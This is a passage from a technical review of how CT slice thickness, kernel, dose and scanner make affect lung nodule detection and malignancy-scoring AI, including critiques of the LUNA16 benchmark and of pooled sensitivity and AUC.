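The baseline of 45.2% suggests that something went wrong in the test, though Soliman presents it as the kind of drop that happens when a model is tested on an external dataset. The model was trained on LUNA16, which was drawn from LIDC-IDRI, so most of the 21 scans were probably in its training data. NVIDIA's *monai_lung_nodule_ct_detection*, the model's download page, gives an average recall of 0.998 on the LUNA16 scans held back for validation. The scoring rules differ, but the gap is very large for such similar scans.

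The reference standard is one possible cause. Soliman, like LUNA16, required agreement from three radiologists, but it has six nodules per scan, compared with 1.3 in LUNA16. The selection of scans could explain some of that difference, and tiny nodules may explain more. Another possible cause is misalignment between the model's marks and the radiologists'. The model found none of the ten nodules in one scan, and in another it made confident marks that matched neither of the two nodules. NVIDIA warns that one coordinate setting depends on the image format, and a wrong setting could produce misses like these.

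The rule for matching marks to nodules was too lenient to explain the low baseline. Soliman accepted any mark within 15 mm of a nodule and attributed this limit to LUNA16. LUNA16's actual limit is the nodule's radius, so for a 6 mm nodule Soliman accepted marks in a region 125 times as large by volume. A false alarm on a nearby vessel could easily count as a hit.

Soliman reports in the later slice-position paper that the same model reached 78.2% on 154 scans, also with the three-radiologist rule. The loss at 5 mm was also smaller. On nodules that all four radiologists marked, sensitivity fell by 13 percentage points (16% of the baseline), compared with 19 points (42%) in the 21-scan test. The direction of the effect is believable because each nodule served as its own comparison, but the 42% figure shouldn't be used to predict the loss elsewhere.

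The noise results are weaker evidence still. Halving the simulated dose lost four nodules, and quartering it lost only five. Soliman also mentions that random noise added to a finished image lacks the grain and streaks of a real low-dose scan. The test therefore can't establish that dose matters less than thickness.

### Real reconstructions from 5 mm to 0.25 mm

Paired reconstructions from the raw data avoid these approximations. *Computer-assisted detection of pulmonary nodules* (2005) tested detection software and two radiologists on 20 patients' scans, each reconstructed at slice thicknesses of 4, 2 and 0.75 mm. Thick slices hurt the software's performance far more than the radiologists'. On an area-under-the-curve measure, the software scored 0.18 at 4 mm, 0.57 at 2 mm and 0.80 at 0.75 mm, while the radiologists stayed between 0.62 and 0.70 at every thickness.

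A recent deep learning product also did worse on thick slices, though by much less. In *Performance of a deep-learning-based lung nodule detection system*, Higashibori, Fukumoto and colleagues (2025) tested a Fujifilm detector on 63 patients with confirmed or suspected lung cancer. An ultra-high-resolution Canon scanner produced slices of 5, 1 and 0.25 mm from each scan. The reference standard contained 188 nodules, 100 of them sub-solid (ground-glass or part-solid). The rows below for larger and solid nodules are calculated by subtraction from the published counts.

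| | 5 mm | 1 mm | 0.25 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 188 nodules | 79.8% | 91.5% | 86.7% |
| 121 nodules of 4 to 10 mm | 72.7% | 89.3% | 81.8% |
| 67 larger nodules | 92.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| 100 sub-solid nodules | 69.0% | 87.0% | 80.0% |
| 88 solid nodules | 92.0% | 96.6% | 94.3% |
| False alarms per scan | 2.8 | 5.2 | 4.7 |

The detector found 22 fewer nodules at 5 mm than at 1 mm, and 20 of those were 10 mm or smaller, as averaging across thicker slices predicts. The size of the loss therefore depends on the nodules in the test set, and a set of large solid nodules would show little loss. Fujifilm recommends 5 mm slices for this product, so the drop isn't simply due to using it outside its instructions.

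Some of the difference may come from the detector's threshold. The detector marked more true nodules and more false positives on 1 mm slices, and a lower threshold on the 5 mm slices might have recovered some of the nodules it missed there. A full FROC curve at each thickness would settle this, but Higashibori and colleagues report only one operating point. Their radiologists also set the reference standard on the 1 mm images, which could favour that thickness, though the detector found no additional true nodules on the other two sets.

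Sensitivity was lower with 0.25 mm slices than with 1 mm slices, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Higashibori and colleagues point out that the detector had not been trained on such thin slices, and that noise hid some faint sub-solid nodules. Their scans had an average dose index of 17.8 milligray, far above that of a screening scan, so the noise would probably be worse at a screening dose.

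*Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* (Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test within LUNA16's range of slice thicknesses. It tested a commercial Coreline Soft detector trained on LUNA16 on low-dose screening scans of 300 people in China. Radiologists identified the most worrying nodule in each of the 111 people who had one large enough to count. The detector found 97 of these nodules (87.4%) on 1 mm slices and 93 (83.8%) on 2 mm slices with the same kernel.

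That difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.44), but 111 nodules are too few to rule out a real loss of several percentage points. The 2 mm slices were also an easy test, because the detector's own software made them from the 1 mm images and they overlapped by half, which limits the effect of slice position. Mao and colleagues didn't test slices thicker than 2 mm.

### Nodule size and other measurements

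Thickness also changes the measurements that doctors and malignancy classifiers rely on. Thinner slices made nodule volumes more accurate in all but one of the studies that Guedes Pinto and colleagues reviewed. *Are quantitative features of lung nodules reproducible at different CT acquisition* (2020) measured nodules in 23 cases at eight thicknesses. The standard deviation of the volume measurements was fairly stable below 2 mm, then grew quickly from 1.6% at 2 mm to 4.7% at 5 mm.

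For faint nodules, volume errors can grow even between 1.25 and 2.5 mm. In *Development of a lung nodule volumetry tool for quality assurance assessment*, Siddiki, Gallego Manzano and colleagues (2026) scanned artificial nodules of known size in a model chest four times, moving the model slightly between scans so that the nodules fell at different positions relative to the slices. With a standard kernel and one of the two reconstruction methods, the typical volume error for the denser kind of sub-solid nodule was 6.1% at 0.625 mm, 6.9% at 1.25 mm and 14.7% at 2.5 mm. For solid nodules, it was 3.5%, 4.8% and 7.3% at the same slice spacings.

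With 2.5 mm slices, the measured volumes of the sub-solid nodules were about 15% too small on average. That is only about 5% in diameter, so an 8 mm nodule would measure 7.6 mm, but an error of that size could still move a nodule across the 8 mm threshold in a screening guideline. The 3 mm sub-solid nodules were too faint to measure reliably at any slice thickness, so Siddiki and colleagues excluded them from the comparison.

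Slice thickness may be a bigger problem for classifiers that use texture. *Deep learning–based CT slice synthesis improves radiomic feature reproducibility and discriminative performance* (2026) compared 1 mm and 5 mm reconstructions from 506 patients. Only 0.9% of the calculated image features agreed closely between the two. A model with a fixed cut-off on such features could give the same nodule a different risk score at each thickness. Its AUC might change less if the scores still ranked the nodules in roughly the same order.

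### What LUNA16 can test

LUNA16 has no scans with slices thicker than 2.5 mm, so a detector could do equally well on the dataset's thinnest and thickest slices and still miss many small nodules at a hospital that stores 5 mm slices.

LUNA16 can't provide a paired comparison of slice thicknesses, even within its own thickness range. LIDC-IDRI has 1,018 scans from 1,010 patients, so almost every patient appears once, at one thickness. Anyone who compares LUNA16's thin scans with its thicker ones is also comparing different people with different nodules.

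Researchers can still make thick slices from the thin ones, as Narayanan and colleagues did. The 192 scans they used contain 268 nodules, enough to show a large drop in a current detector's performance at 5 mm, but a small loss between 1.25 and 2.5 mm would be harder to see. Averaging thin slices only approximates a real 5 mm reconstruction, which would require raw scanner data that the collection doesn't include.

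LUNA16 could also support a better study of slice position. Its files give the position of every slice and the centre of every nodule, and at least 283 of its scans have 2.5 mm slices placed edge to edge. In those scans, a 3 mm nodule keeps all of its contrast along its central line when it is centred in a slice, but only 60% when a slice boundary cuts it in half. Nodules of 5 mm or more keep all of it in both positions, so any effect should be confined to the smallest nodules. The study might still understate the effect, because the radiologists may have missed some nodules that a boundary cut in half, or measured them at under 3 mm.

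## What kernel, dose and scanner make do to the same nodule

Researchers can use paired reconstructions to compare kernels as well as slice thicknesses. In these tests, a sharp kernel barely changes how many nodules a detector finds. It shifts measured diameters by a fraction of a millimetre, and it made one commercial product label most solid nodules as calcified. Dose is harder to study because a second dose requires a second scan, so most of the evidence comes from simulated noise and model chests. There is even less evidence on manufacturers, because a fair comparison would require scanning the same patient on two machines.

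### Sharpness and noise

Back-projection without a filter gives a blurred image, because it smears each measurement along the whole path of the X-ray beam. The kernel corrects this by strengthening fine detail more than coarse detail, but this also strengthens noise, which contains fine detail too. A soft kernel limits the noise by fading out the finest detail, while a sharp kernel keeps or exaggerates that detail.

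The simplest filter, the ramp, amplifies detail in proportion to its spatial frequency (how fine it is) up to a cutoff and removes everything finer. In theory, noise grows as the cutoff frequency to the power of 1.5, so halving the cutoff reduces noise to about 35% of its former level but doubles the size of the smallest visible detail. Wiegmann and Ford, in *Resolution–noise characteristics of common FDK filter kernels*, reconstructed the same small-animal CT data with four filters at four cutoffs. They point out that sharpness and noise depend on the filter and cutoff together, and that studies in their field often report neither setting.

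Dose affects noise because the detector counts X-ray photons, which arrive at random. A count of N photons typically varies by √N, so its relative error is 1/√N. The photon count is proportional to dose, so noise is proportional to 1/√dose. If a scan has noise of 10 HU, the same scan has about 14 HU at half the dose and 20 HU at a quarter of the dose.

Simulating the quarter-dose scan requires adding about 17 HU of noise to the original image, because independent noise adds as squares (10² + 17.3² = 20²). Simulating half the dose requires 10 HU, so the quarter-dose scan should have 73% more added noise than the half-dose scan. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Soliman describes the added noise as proportional to one over the square root of dose, which would make it only 41% higher. If the software did this, it may partly explain why the detector did almost equally well at the two simulated doses.

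### Kernels from different manufacturers

Siemens labels its kernels with codes such as B30f (soft) and B80f (sharp), while GE uses names such as STANDARD and LUNG. Each label stands for a filter curve, and two manufacturers can use nearly the same curve under different labels. Researchers therefore often group kernels by sharpness. *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques* (2025) describes its smooth, medium and sharp kernels by their nearest Siemens equivalents, and Bodard and colleagues sorted kernels from several manufacturers into smooth and sharp groups.

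*Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (Soliman, June 2026) tested whether such kernels also affect a detector similarly. It used 737 nodules from GE, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba scanners, each with a soft and a sharp reconstruction, and the same LUNA16-trained RetinaNet as Soliman's slice-thickness studies. For each nodule, Soliman recorded the network's internal numbers for both images and subtracted one set from the other to cancel out the nodule's own appearance.

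The average change from soft to sharp kernels pointed in nearly the same direction for all four manufacturers, with cosine similarities between 0.91 and 0.96 (1 means identical directions). Soliman also trained a simple classifier to tell soft from sharp on three manufacturers' images and tested it on the fourth. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the network layer, which is about as good as when it was trained and tested on one manufacturer's images.

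This is good evidence that the effect mostly isn't specific to each manufacturer, at least inside this detector, although Soliman had expected it to be. But cosine similarity ignores the size of a change, so one manufacturer's sharp kernel could still have a much stronger effect than another's. The test also didn't count missed nodules or measure size errors by manufacturer.

Images that share a kernel name aren't necessarily similar. In the test-object scans Soliman used, images made with filtered back-projection and iterative reconstruction were both labeled STANDARD but had different noise.

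### Measured size

Soliman's main test used paired NLST reconstructions with the B30f and B80f kernels. The detector found 155 nodules in both versions. The mean absolute difference between the two reported diameters was 0.27 mm. Eight nodules (5.2%) crossed 6 or 8 mm, the thresholds at which the Fleischner Society's guidelines change the recommended follow-up.

A 0.27 mm change is less than the 0.41 mm that Soliman takes as the normal variation between repeat scans, and far less than the variation in manual measurement. Snoeckx and colleagues report that the same reader's repeat measurements can differ by up to 1.4 mm in either direction. But a 0.27 mm change alters the volume of an 8 mm nodule by about 10%, and even a small shift can move a nodule across a threshold it is already close to.

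Soliman then extended the analysis to 367 nodules in 110 patients, counting a crossing only if the diameter changed by more than 0.41 mm. A threshold was crossed by 12% of nodules of 6 to 10 mm (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%) and 5.9% of those between 3 and 6 mm. No nodule larger than 10 mm could cross one, because the matching rule discarded pairs whose diameters differed by more than 2 mm, and such a nodule would have to shrink by more than that to reach 8 mm. The rule may also have removed some real large changes among smaller nodules.

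Measurements of artificial nodules suggest how a kernel changes a nodule's measured size. Software usually places a nodule's edge at a set density threshold. Siddiki and colleagues found that the choice of threshold hardly affected the measured volume of solid nodules with GE's LUNG kernel. With the STANDARD kernel, which they combined with a different reconstruction method, a low threshold made small nodules measure too large and a high one made them measure too small. A blurred edge would have this effect, because the density falls gradually and the measured boundary moves with the threshold. In their analysis, kernel and nodule size contributed most to the average volume error, while slice thickness and spacing mainly affected how much repeat measurements varied.

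### Detection confidence

The detector found 155 nodules with both kernels, and its confidence in them did not differ significantly between kernels (p = 0.22). Soliman concludes that kernels affect measurement but not detection. The design can't support the claim about detection, because the comparison leaves out any nodule that the detector found with one kernel and missed with the other.

Soliman also changed noise, kernel and slice thickness one at a time in about 180 LIDC-IDRI cases. Simulated noise lowered the detector's confidence, mostly for nodules under 6 mm, but did not affect their measured size. The simulated kernel change affected measured size but did not lower confidence. The p-values are tiny (5.9 × 10⁻³² for the difference in confidence between noise and kernel), but they don't measure how large the drop was, and misses remained rare. Soliman calls the drop in confidence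 an early warning rather than a measured loss of sensitivity.

The simulated kernel change also differed from the real one. It shifted diameters by about 1 mm, roughly four times as much as the real change did. But the real change shifted Soliman's measure of fine image texture about eight times as much as the simulated one, and raised fine-grained noise about fivefold. If noise lowers confidence, confidence should therefore have been lower on the sharp B80f images too. Sharper edges may have made up for the noise, or the most affected nodules may have dropped out of the comparison. The simulated noise may also have differed from real noise.

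All of these results come from one detector and mostly solid nodules. Soliman expects ground-glass nodules to be more fragile, which is plausible because they stand out less from the surrounding lung.

### An independent reader in Chinese screening

Mao and colleagues, who also compared 1 and 2 mm slices, avoided the selection problem by starting from nodules that radiologists had identified. All 300 participants were scanned in Tianjin in 2017 and 2018 on the same model of Siemens scanner. The Coreline Soft product analyzed the scans on its own, and no radiologist corrected its results.

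The radiologists' 111 reference nodules were "risk-dominant", meaning each had the largest solid part of any nodule in its scan, excluding calcified nodules and those under 30 mm³ (about 4 mm across). The software had to decide whether each scan contained such a nodule. The 1 mm columns compare a medium-soft kernel with a sharp one, and the 2 mm columns compare it with a soft one.

| | Medium-soft (D45f), 1 mm | Sharp (B80f), 1 mm | Medium-soft (D45f), 2 mm | Soft (B30f), 2 mm |
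|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with a risk-dominant nodule, correctly flagged | 86 of 111 (77.5%) | 35 of 111 (31.5%) | 83 of 111 (74.8%) | 83 of 111 (74.8%) |
| Scans without one, correctly cleared | 165 of 189 (87.3%) | 172 of 189 (91.0%) | 161 of 189 (85.2%) | 162 of 189 (85.7%) |
| Reference nodules detected | 97 of 111 (87.4%) | 91 of 111 (82.0%) | 93 of 111 (83.8%) | 94 of 111 (84.7%) |
| Nodule type agreed with radiologists | 50 of 57 (87.7%) | 11 of 62 (17.7%) | 43 of 55 (78.2%) | 32 of 53 (60.4%) |

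The sharp kernel cut scan-level sensitivity by more than half, although the software still found most of the nodules. It failed to flag 76 scans, and in 58 of those it had found the right nodule but misclassified it as calcified. Calcified nodules don't count as risk-dominant, so the software treated these scans as negative. Classifying those 58 nodules correctly would have raised its sensitivity with the sharp kernel to 84%.

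Sharp kernels can overshoot at edges, making a small solid nodule look denser than it is, which may be why the software reported calcium. With the soft kernel, the software made the opposite mistake and classified 16 of 53 nodules as non-solid when the radiologists had classified them as solid, compared with 8 of 55 with the medium-soft kernel at the same slice thickness.

The comparison of nodule types somewhat favours the medium-soft kernel, because the radiologists used images made with that kernel to assign the types. The comparison also includes only the largest nodule the software found in each scan, so the four columns contain slightly different nodules. Neither problem could plausibly explain a drop from 88% to 18%.

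The difference in detection between the medium-soft and sharp kernels at 1 mm was not significant (p = 0.26). That p-value implies that the software found about 13 nodules only with the medium-soft kernel and about 7 only with the sharp one. The kernel changed which nodules the software found more than how many, though the sharp kernel could still lower the true detection rate by several percentage points. Soliman's comparison would have excluded all of these nodules.

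In both studies, a kernel as sharp as B80f didn't cause a large loss of detection for a detector trained on LUNA16. Their other results don't conflict, because Soliman's detector doesn't classify nodule type and Mao and colleagues didn't compare the software's size measurements between kernels. Together, the studies suggest that a benchmark that scores only detection, as LUNA16 does, could miss most of the harm a kernel does to a complete screening product.

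### Real dose changes in a model chest

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading*, tested four commercial CAD systems on artificial nodules in a model chest. They arranged the nodules in 60 ways, with 169 nodule positions in total, and scanned each arrangement at standard, low and ultra-low doses on a Siemens scanner. They reconstructed every scan with a soft and a sharp kernel and three reconstruction methods. The low dose was 1.76 milligray, roughly a screening dose, and the ultra-low dose was 0.15 milligray, or 1/38 of the standard dose.

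| Sensitivity | Standard dose | Low dose | Ultra-low dose | Soft kernel | Sharp kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferRead CT Lung | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Siemens Lung CAD | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| uAI-ChestCare | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| LungDoc | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Three of the four products lost about 1 percentage point at the low dose and 7 to 11 points at the ultra-low dose. The loss was greatest for faint nodules. InferRead's sensitivity for ground-glass nodules fell from 0.93 at the standard dose to 0.65 at the ultra-low dose, while its sensitivity for solid nodules fell only from 0.98 to 0.95. The Siemens product did better as the dose fell, which is hard to explain by noise.

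The sharp kernel lowered the sensitivity of all four products by 4 to 10 percentage points, and InferRead's specificity fell from 0.90 to 0.66. This seems to conflict with the two patient studies, but the kernel figures are averages over all three doses, and the sharp kernel probably reduced performance most at the ultra-low dose, where the images were already very noisy. The artificial nodules were also smooth and round, so the sensitivities may not apply to patients.

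The effects on volume were less consistent, with the sharp kernel moving the volume error in one direction for two products and in the opposite direction for the other two. Chen and colleagues also noticed products classifying solid nodules as calcified, but they don't report this separately by kernel. Mao and colleagues found the same mistake with the sharp kernel.

### Texture features and malignancy scores

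Many malignancy classifiers, especially older ones, use radiomic features, formulas that describe a nodule's density, texture or shape. Three tests from 2019 and 2022 measured how scan settings affect these features or the models built on them.

In *Are quantitative features of lung nodules reproducible at different CT acquisition*, Erdal, Demirer and colleagues (2019) reconstructed each of 23 nodules in 320 ways, combining four doses (three of them simulated), ten Siemens kernels and eight slice thicknesses. They calculated 28 density and texture features and counted how often a feature showed no significant change between two settings. They also compared the nodules' volume measurements across slice thicknesses.

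| Change, with the other two settings held fixed | Features without a significant change |
|---|---|
| Full dose to half dose | 53% |
| Full dose to one-eighth dose | 22% |
| 1 mm to 2 mm slices | 31% |
| 1 mm to 5 mm slices | 21% |
| Soft kernel (B31f) to medium kernel (B40f) | 52% |
| Soft kernel (B31f) to very sharp kernel (B70f) | 4% |

In Erdal and colleagues' results, the largest kernel change affected more features than any change in slice thickness or dose, although they conclude that thickness matters most. Changing the kernel couldn't alter measured shape in this study, because they used the same outline of each nodule for all kernels and doses at a given thickness. In practice, software would draw a new outline for each image, so shape features might change too.

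The setting that matters most may depend on the type of nodule. In *The Effect of CT Scan Parameters*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2019) scanned artificial nodules and found that changing the kernel altered 19 of 20 features and changing the dose altered 18. Slice thickness had the largest effect on solid nodules, while kernel had the largest effect on ground-glass-like ones. The researchers attribute this to noise, which is more prominent in faint nodules.

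Features agreed best in Erdal and colleagues' thickest, smoothest images, perhaps because those images contain less texture to disagree about. That doesn't make such images better for diagnosis. In 2022, researchers in Beijing reported on 696 patients with nodules of up to 3 cm. They trained a separate radiomic model for each combination of nodule size and scan setting, and obtained these AUCs for malignancy:

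| Nodule diameter | 1.25 mm, sharp | 5 mm, sharp | 5 mm, smooth | Random mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1 to 2 cm | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 2 to 3 cm | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

For the smallest nodules, thin slices with a sharp kernel were clearly best. The thin slices probably account for most of the advantage, because switching kernels with 5 mm slices changed the AUC by no more than 0.04 in any nodule size group. The study had no group with thin slices and a smooth kernel, so the kernel's effect on thin slices remains unknown. Each model was also trained for its own setting, so the results don't show how a trained model performs on scans made with an unfamiliar kernel.

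Deep learning models may be less sensitive to these differences than the formulas are. *Significance of Image Reconstruction Parameters for Future Lung Cancer Risk Prediction* (Simon, Mikhael et al., 2024) tested Sybil, an open model that estimates a patient's lung cancer risk from a whole scan. In 1,961 pairs of NLST reconstructions, its AUC for cancer within a year was 0.98 with both a standard and a lung kernel. In another 1,049 pairs, it was 0.84 with a standard kernel and 0.86 with a bone kernel, though the confidence intervals were wide. Sybil was developed on NLST scans, which probably included these kernels. The paper also found no significant difference between Siemens and Toshiba scanners, but that comparison used different patients rather than paired reconstructions.

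Individual scores can change even when AUC is stable. In *Influence of CT dose reduction on AI-driven malignancy estimation* (2023), Peters, Solomon and colleagues added noise to scans of 196 malignant nodules and ran a commercial classifier that scores risk from 1 to 10. At a simulated 25% of the original dose, 13 nodules (7%) moved to a different risk group. At 5%, 29 nodules (15%) did, 22 of them to a lower group. Nodules near a cutoff can be expected to move in both directions, but the downward trend at 5% suggests that heavy noise can hide signs of cancer. The set had no benign nodules, so Peters and colleagues couldn't test whether the classifier became worse at distinguishing malignant from benign nodules.

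The table lists these results alongside those for slice thickness. "Strong" means that several tests on the same nodules agree, "moderate" means one good test or several with a shared weakness, and "weak" means small, simulated, indirect or conflicting evidence.

| | Slice thickness | Kernel | Dose | Scanner make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Clear loss at 5 mm, little up to 2.5 mm (strong) | Small loss or none at ordinary doses (moderate) | Little loss at screening dose, more far below it (moderate) | No test on the same nodules |
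| Measured size | Larger errors above 2 mm (strong) | Shifts of about 0.3 mm (moderate) | Depends on the product (weak) | No test on the same nodules |
| Nodule type | No clear change from 1 to 2 mm (weak) | Large change with a very sharp kernel in one product (moderate) | No separate test | No test on the same nodules |
| Malignancy score | Texture features change; Sybil's AUC was stable (moderate) | Texture features change; Sybil's AUC was stable (moderate) | Some nodules change risk group (weak) | No clear difference, in different patients (weak) |

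## Why pooled scores and subgroup scores can mislead

LUNA16's single score averages over all its scanners and settings, so it may be a poor guide to accuracy at another hospital. Breaking that score down by slice thickness or manufacturer compares different patients, so a gap between subgroups may come from the patients instead of the scanner or setting. Paired tests avoid this second problem by changing one setting and keeping the nodule the same.

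### The mix behind a pooled sensitivity

Pooled sensitivity is a weighted average of the sensitivities in each stratum:

pooled sensitivity = w₁ × S₁ + w₂ × S₂ + …

S₁ is the sensitivity in the first stratum, w₁ is that stratum's share of the reference nodules, and the shares add up to 1. (Kooi prints the formula without the shares. With sensitivities of 100% and 50% for two manufacturers, that version would give 150%.)

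Suppose a detector finds 95% of nodules on thin slices and 75% on thick ones. If half the nodules in a test set are on thin slices and half are on thick ones, the pooled sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.85. At a hospital where 90% of the nodules are on thick slices, the same detector's sensitivity is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.77.

The hospital couldn't have predicted this from the 0.85 alone. A detector that finds 85% of nodules on both thin and thick slices would also score 0.85 on the even mix, and so would one that finds all the nodules on thin slices and 70% on thick ones. At the thick-slice hospital, the first would still find 85%, but the second would find only 73%.

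The weights are shares of nodules, which can differ from shares of scans. Narayanan and colleagues used 192 LUNA16 scans with 1.25 mm slices and 283 with 2.5 mm slices. The scans with thinner slices made up 40% of the total but contained 45% of the nodules.

### One threshold, uneven false alarms

The formula works when the detector uses the same score threshold on every scan, as it does at each point on a FROC curve. But the false-alarm rate at that point is an average over the whole test set, which may include scans with very different rates.

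For example, suppose a detector averages one false alarm per scan across LUNA16's 888 scans. It could be raising 0.4 per scan on the 502 scans with soft or standard kernels (about 201 in total) and 1.78 per scan on the 386 with sharper kernels (about 687). A hospital that uses only sharper kernels would then get nearly twice as many false alarms per scan as the benchmark average.

This also affects comparisons of sensitivity. If the detector found 90% of nodules in both groups, it would still perform worse on the sharper images, because it would raise more than four times as many false alarms per scan to reach 90%.

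Real false-alarm rates can be as uneven as those in the invented kernel example. *Optimization of a chest computed tomography protocol*, a 2020 study, tested a detection system on a model chest with artificial ground-glass nodules, using 60 scans at each of three slice thicknesses. The system raised 0.97 false alarms per scan at 0.625 mm, 0.70 at 1.25 mm and 0.13 at 2.5 mm. The average over all 180 scans is 0.6, more than four times the rate at 2.5 mm. The system found no more than 16% of these nodules at any thickness, so the exact rates may not apply to other detectors.

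A few patients can also account for many of the false alarms. Setio and colleagues note that movement, extreme noise and interstitial lung disease, which scars or inflames the lung tissue, can each produce many false alarms in one scan. LUNA16 counts up to 100 marks per scan, and its strictest setting allows only 111 false alarms across all 888 scans, so one very bad scan could in principle use up most of that allowance.

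AUC has a similar problem because it also compares nodules from different strata. Suppose a malignancy classifier scores a malignant nodule 60 and a benign one 40 on soft-kernel scans, and 90 and 70 on sharp-kernel scans. It ranks the two nodules correctly within each kernel, so both AUCs are 1. In the pooled set, the benign nodule at 70 outranks the malignant one at 60. Only three of the four malignant-benign pairs are in the right order, so the pooled AUC is 0.75.

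### When rankings depend on the mix

A shared test set still ranks models fairly on its own mix of cases, because every model is scored by the same rules on the same hard nodules and noisy scans. The ranking may change on another mix, depending on how the models compare within each subgroup.

Setio and colleagues broke down LUNA16 results by nodule type, though not by scanner or setting. Nodule types illustrate the point well because false alarms don't belong to any type, so the overall CPM is exactly the weighted average of the CPMs for each type. The two leading systems in the detection track were ZNET and one from the company Aidence:

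| Nodule type | Nodules | ZNET | Aidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 933 | 0.836 | 0.819 |
| Part-solid | 189 | 0.735 | 0.776 |
| Non-solid | 64 | 0.663 | 0.730 |
| **All** | **1,186** | **0.811** | **0.807** |

ZNET came first because 79% of the nodules were solid. If fewer than about 74% were solid, and the ratio between the other two types stayed the same, Aidence would lead. If half were solid, Aidence would score 0.792 and ZNET 0.776. These differences could be due to chance, since the overall gap is about five nodules and the gap on non-solid nodules is about four. But the mix of nodule types affects pooled scores in the same way when the gaps are larger.

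CUMedVis, the winner of the candidate-rejection track, had a safer lead because it would have ranked first with any mix of nodule types. It scored between 0.907 and 0.912 on all three types, and none of the other four systems scored above 0.893 on any type.

For scan settings, the closest equivalent is the comparison of three detection systems by Jacobs and colleagues, which MeVis, the maker of two of them, partly funded. They split the 888 scans by contrast agent, by slice thickness (under 2 mm or not) and by kernel. MeVis's Herakles did best in all six groups, so its first place probably doesn't depend on the mix of those settings. (Leading in every group isn't a complete guarantee, because pooling can lower a FROC curve in the same way that it lowers an AUC.)

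ISICAD did substantially worse on sharp-kernel scans. It had been the leading academic system in an earlier challenge, ANODE09, which had only 50 scans, all from one centre with one type of scanner and one protocol. Those scans came from the NELSON trial, which also supplied all of ISICAD's training data, as thin slices with a soft or standard kernel. The ANODE09 ranking was fair for that protocol, but it couldn't reveal ISICAD's weakness on sharp kernels.

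Before LUNA16, papers that reported results on LIDC-IDRI often used different test sets. Setio and colleagues list a 2013 system by Choi and Choi that found 95.3% of nodules at 2.3 false alarms per scan, and a 2015 system by Torres and colleagues that found 80% at 8 false alarms per scan. These scores are hard to compare because Choi and Choi tested on 58 scans with 151 nodules and accepted any nodule that one radiologist had marked, while Torres and colleagues tested on 949 scans with 1,749 nodules and required marks from two radiologists.

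The scans must also have differed in slice thickness. LIDC-IDRI has 897 scans with slices thinner than 3 mm, so at least 52 of the 949 had slices of 3 mm or more. LUNA16 has no scans with slices that thick. Readers therefore can't tell from the two percentages which system was better, and neither percentage belongs in a ranking with LUNA16 scores.

### A gap that slice thickness can't explain

Scoring each scan setting separately keeps the mix of settings from affecting the result, but the differences between those scores may have little to do with the settings. Narayanan and colleagues provide a clear example because they also changed the slice thickness of the same scans.

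They tested their detector on 80 LUNA16 scans with 1.25 mm slices, which contained 116 nodules, and on 100 scans with 2.5 mm slices, which contained 114. They trained it in three ways:

| Training scans | CPM on the 1.25 mm group | CPM on the 2.5 mm group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both thicknesses, unchanged | 0.530 | 0.705 | 0.175 |
| Only the thickness of the test scans | 0.496 | 0.718 | 0.222 |
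| Both thicknesses, with the thin scans averaged to 2.5 mm | 0.544 | 0.723 | 0.179 |

In the first row, the CPM was 0.175 higher on the thicker scans. This gap could be mistaken for the effect of doubling the slice thickness, because the training sets were similar in size (395 and 375 scans) and both mixed the two thicknesses. In the experiment on simulated thickness, however, averaging the thin scans to 2.5 mm raised the CPM by only 0.017. In the last row, the thin test scans had also been averaged to 2.5 mm, so both groups had the same nominal thickness, and the gap was still 0.179.

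Thickness therefore explains little of the gap. Averaging doesn't perfectly reproduce a real 2.5 mm reconstruction, but the difference would have to be very large to change this conclusion. Chance alone is also unlikely to explain the gap. The two groups' confidence intervals for the area under the FROC curve, measured up to ten false alarms per scan, overlap slightly in the first row but not in the other two.

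The difference began in the detector's first stage, which proposed 106 of the 116 nodules in the thin group (91.4%) and 110 of the 114 in the thick group (96.5%). That five-point difference can't explain a CPM gap of 0.175, so most of the gap must have come from the second stage. The thin group probably had nodules that were harder to detect, more structures that resemble nodules, or both.

### Institutions and nodule sizes

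One possible cause is the institution, because the seven centres that supplied LIDC-IDRI each had their own patients and scanning habits. A centre that usually stored 1.25 mm slices might have treated different patients from one that stored 2.5 mm slices. Armato and colleagues note that a nodule in the collection could be a primary cancer, a metastasis (a tumour that has spread from elsewhere) or harmless. If the thin scans came more often from patients with metastases, for example, the nodules in those scans might be smaller and more numerous.

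The centres also chose which scans to submit. They left out scans that were too noisy to interpret and, based on a quick check, aimed for no more than about six nodules of 3 to 30 mm per scan. Centres may have applied these rules differently from one another.

Narayanan and colleagues' full thin-slice group had 1.40 nodules per scan and the thick-slice group had 1.14, which suggests that the patients differed. But no published count seems to break down slice thickness by centre, and nobody seems to have tested whether the centres explain the gap in scores.

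Nodule size might also explain the difference between the groups. This conjecture is easier to check because LUNA16's annotations include diameters, though Narayanan and colleagues don't compare nodule sizes between the groups. In Jacobs and colleagues' study, Herakles found 77% of nodules under 6 mm and 84% of larger ones, among the 777 nodules that all four radiologists had marked. At those rates, its sensitivity would differ by roughly 7 percentage points between the groups even if one contained only small nodules and the other only large ones.

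Narayanan and colleagues' detector had a different design from Herakles and may have depended more on nodule size. Still, for size alone to explain the gap, it would need a much stronger effect than it had on Herakles, and nodule sizes would have to differ much more between the two groups than is likely with ordinary scans. Nodule type could also contribute, since 30% of the nodules Herakles missed were sub-solid. Kernel and dose could differ between the groups too, and nobody seems to have checked these either.

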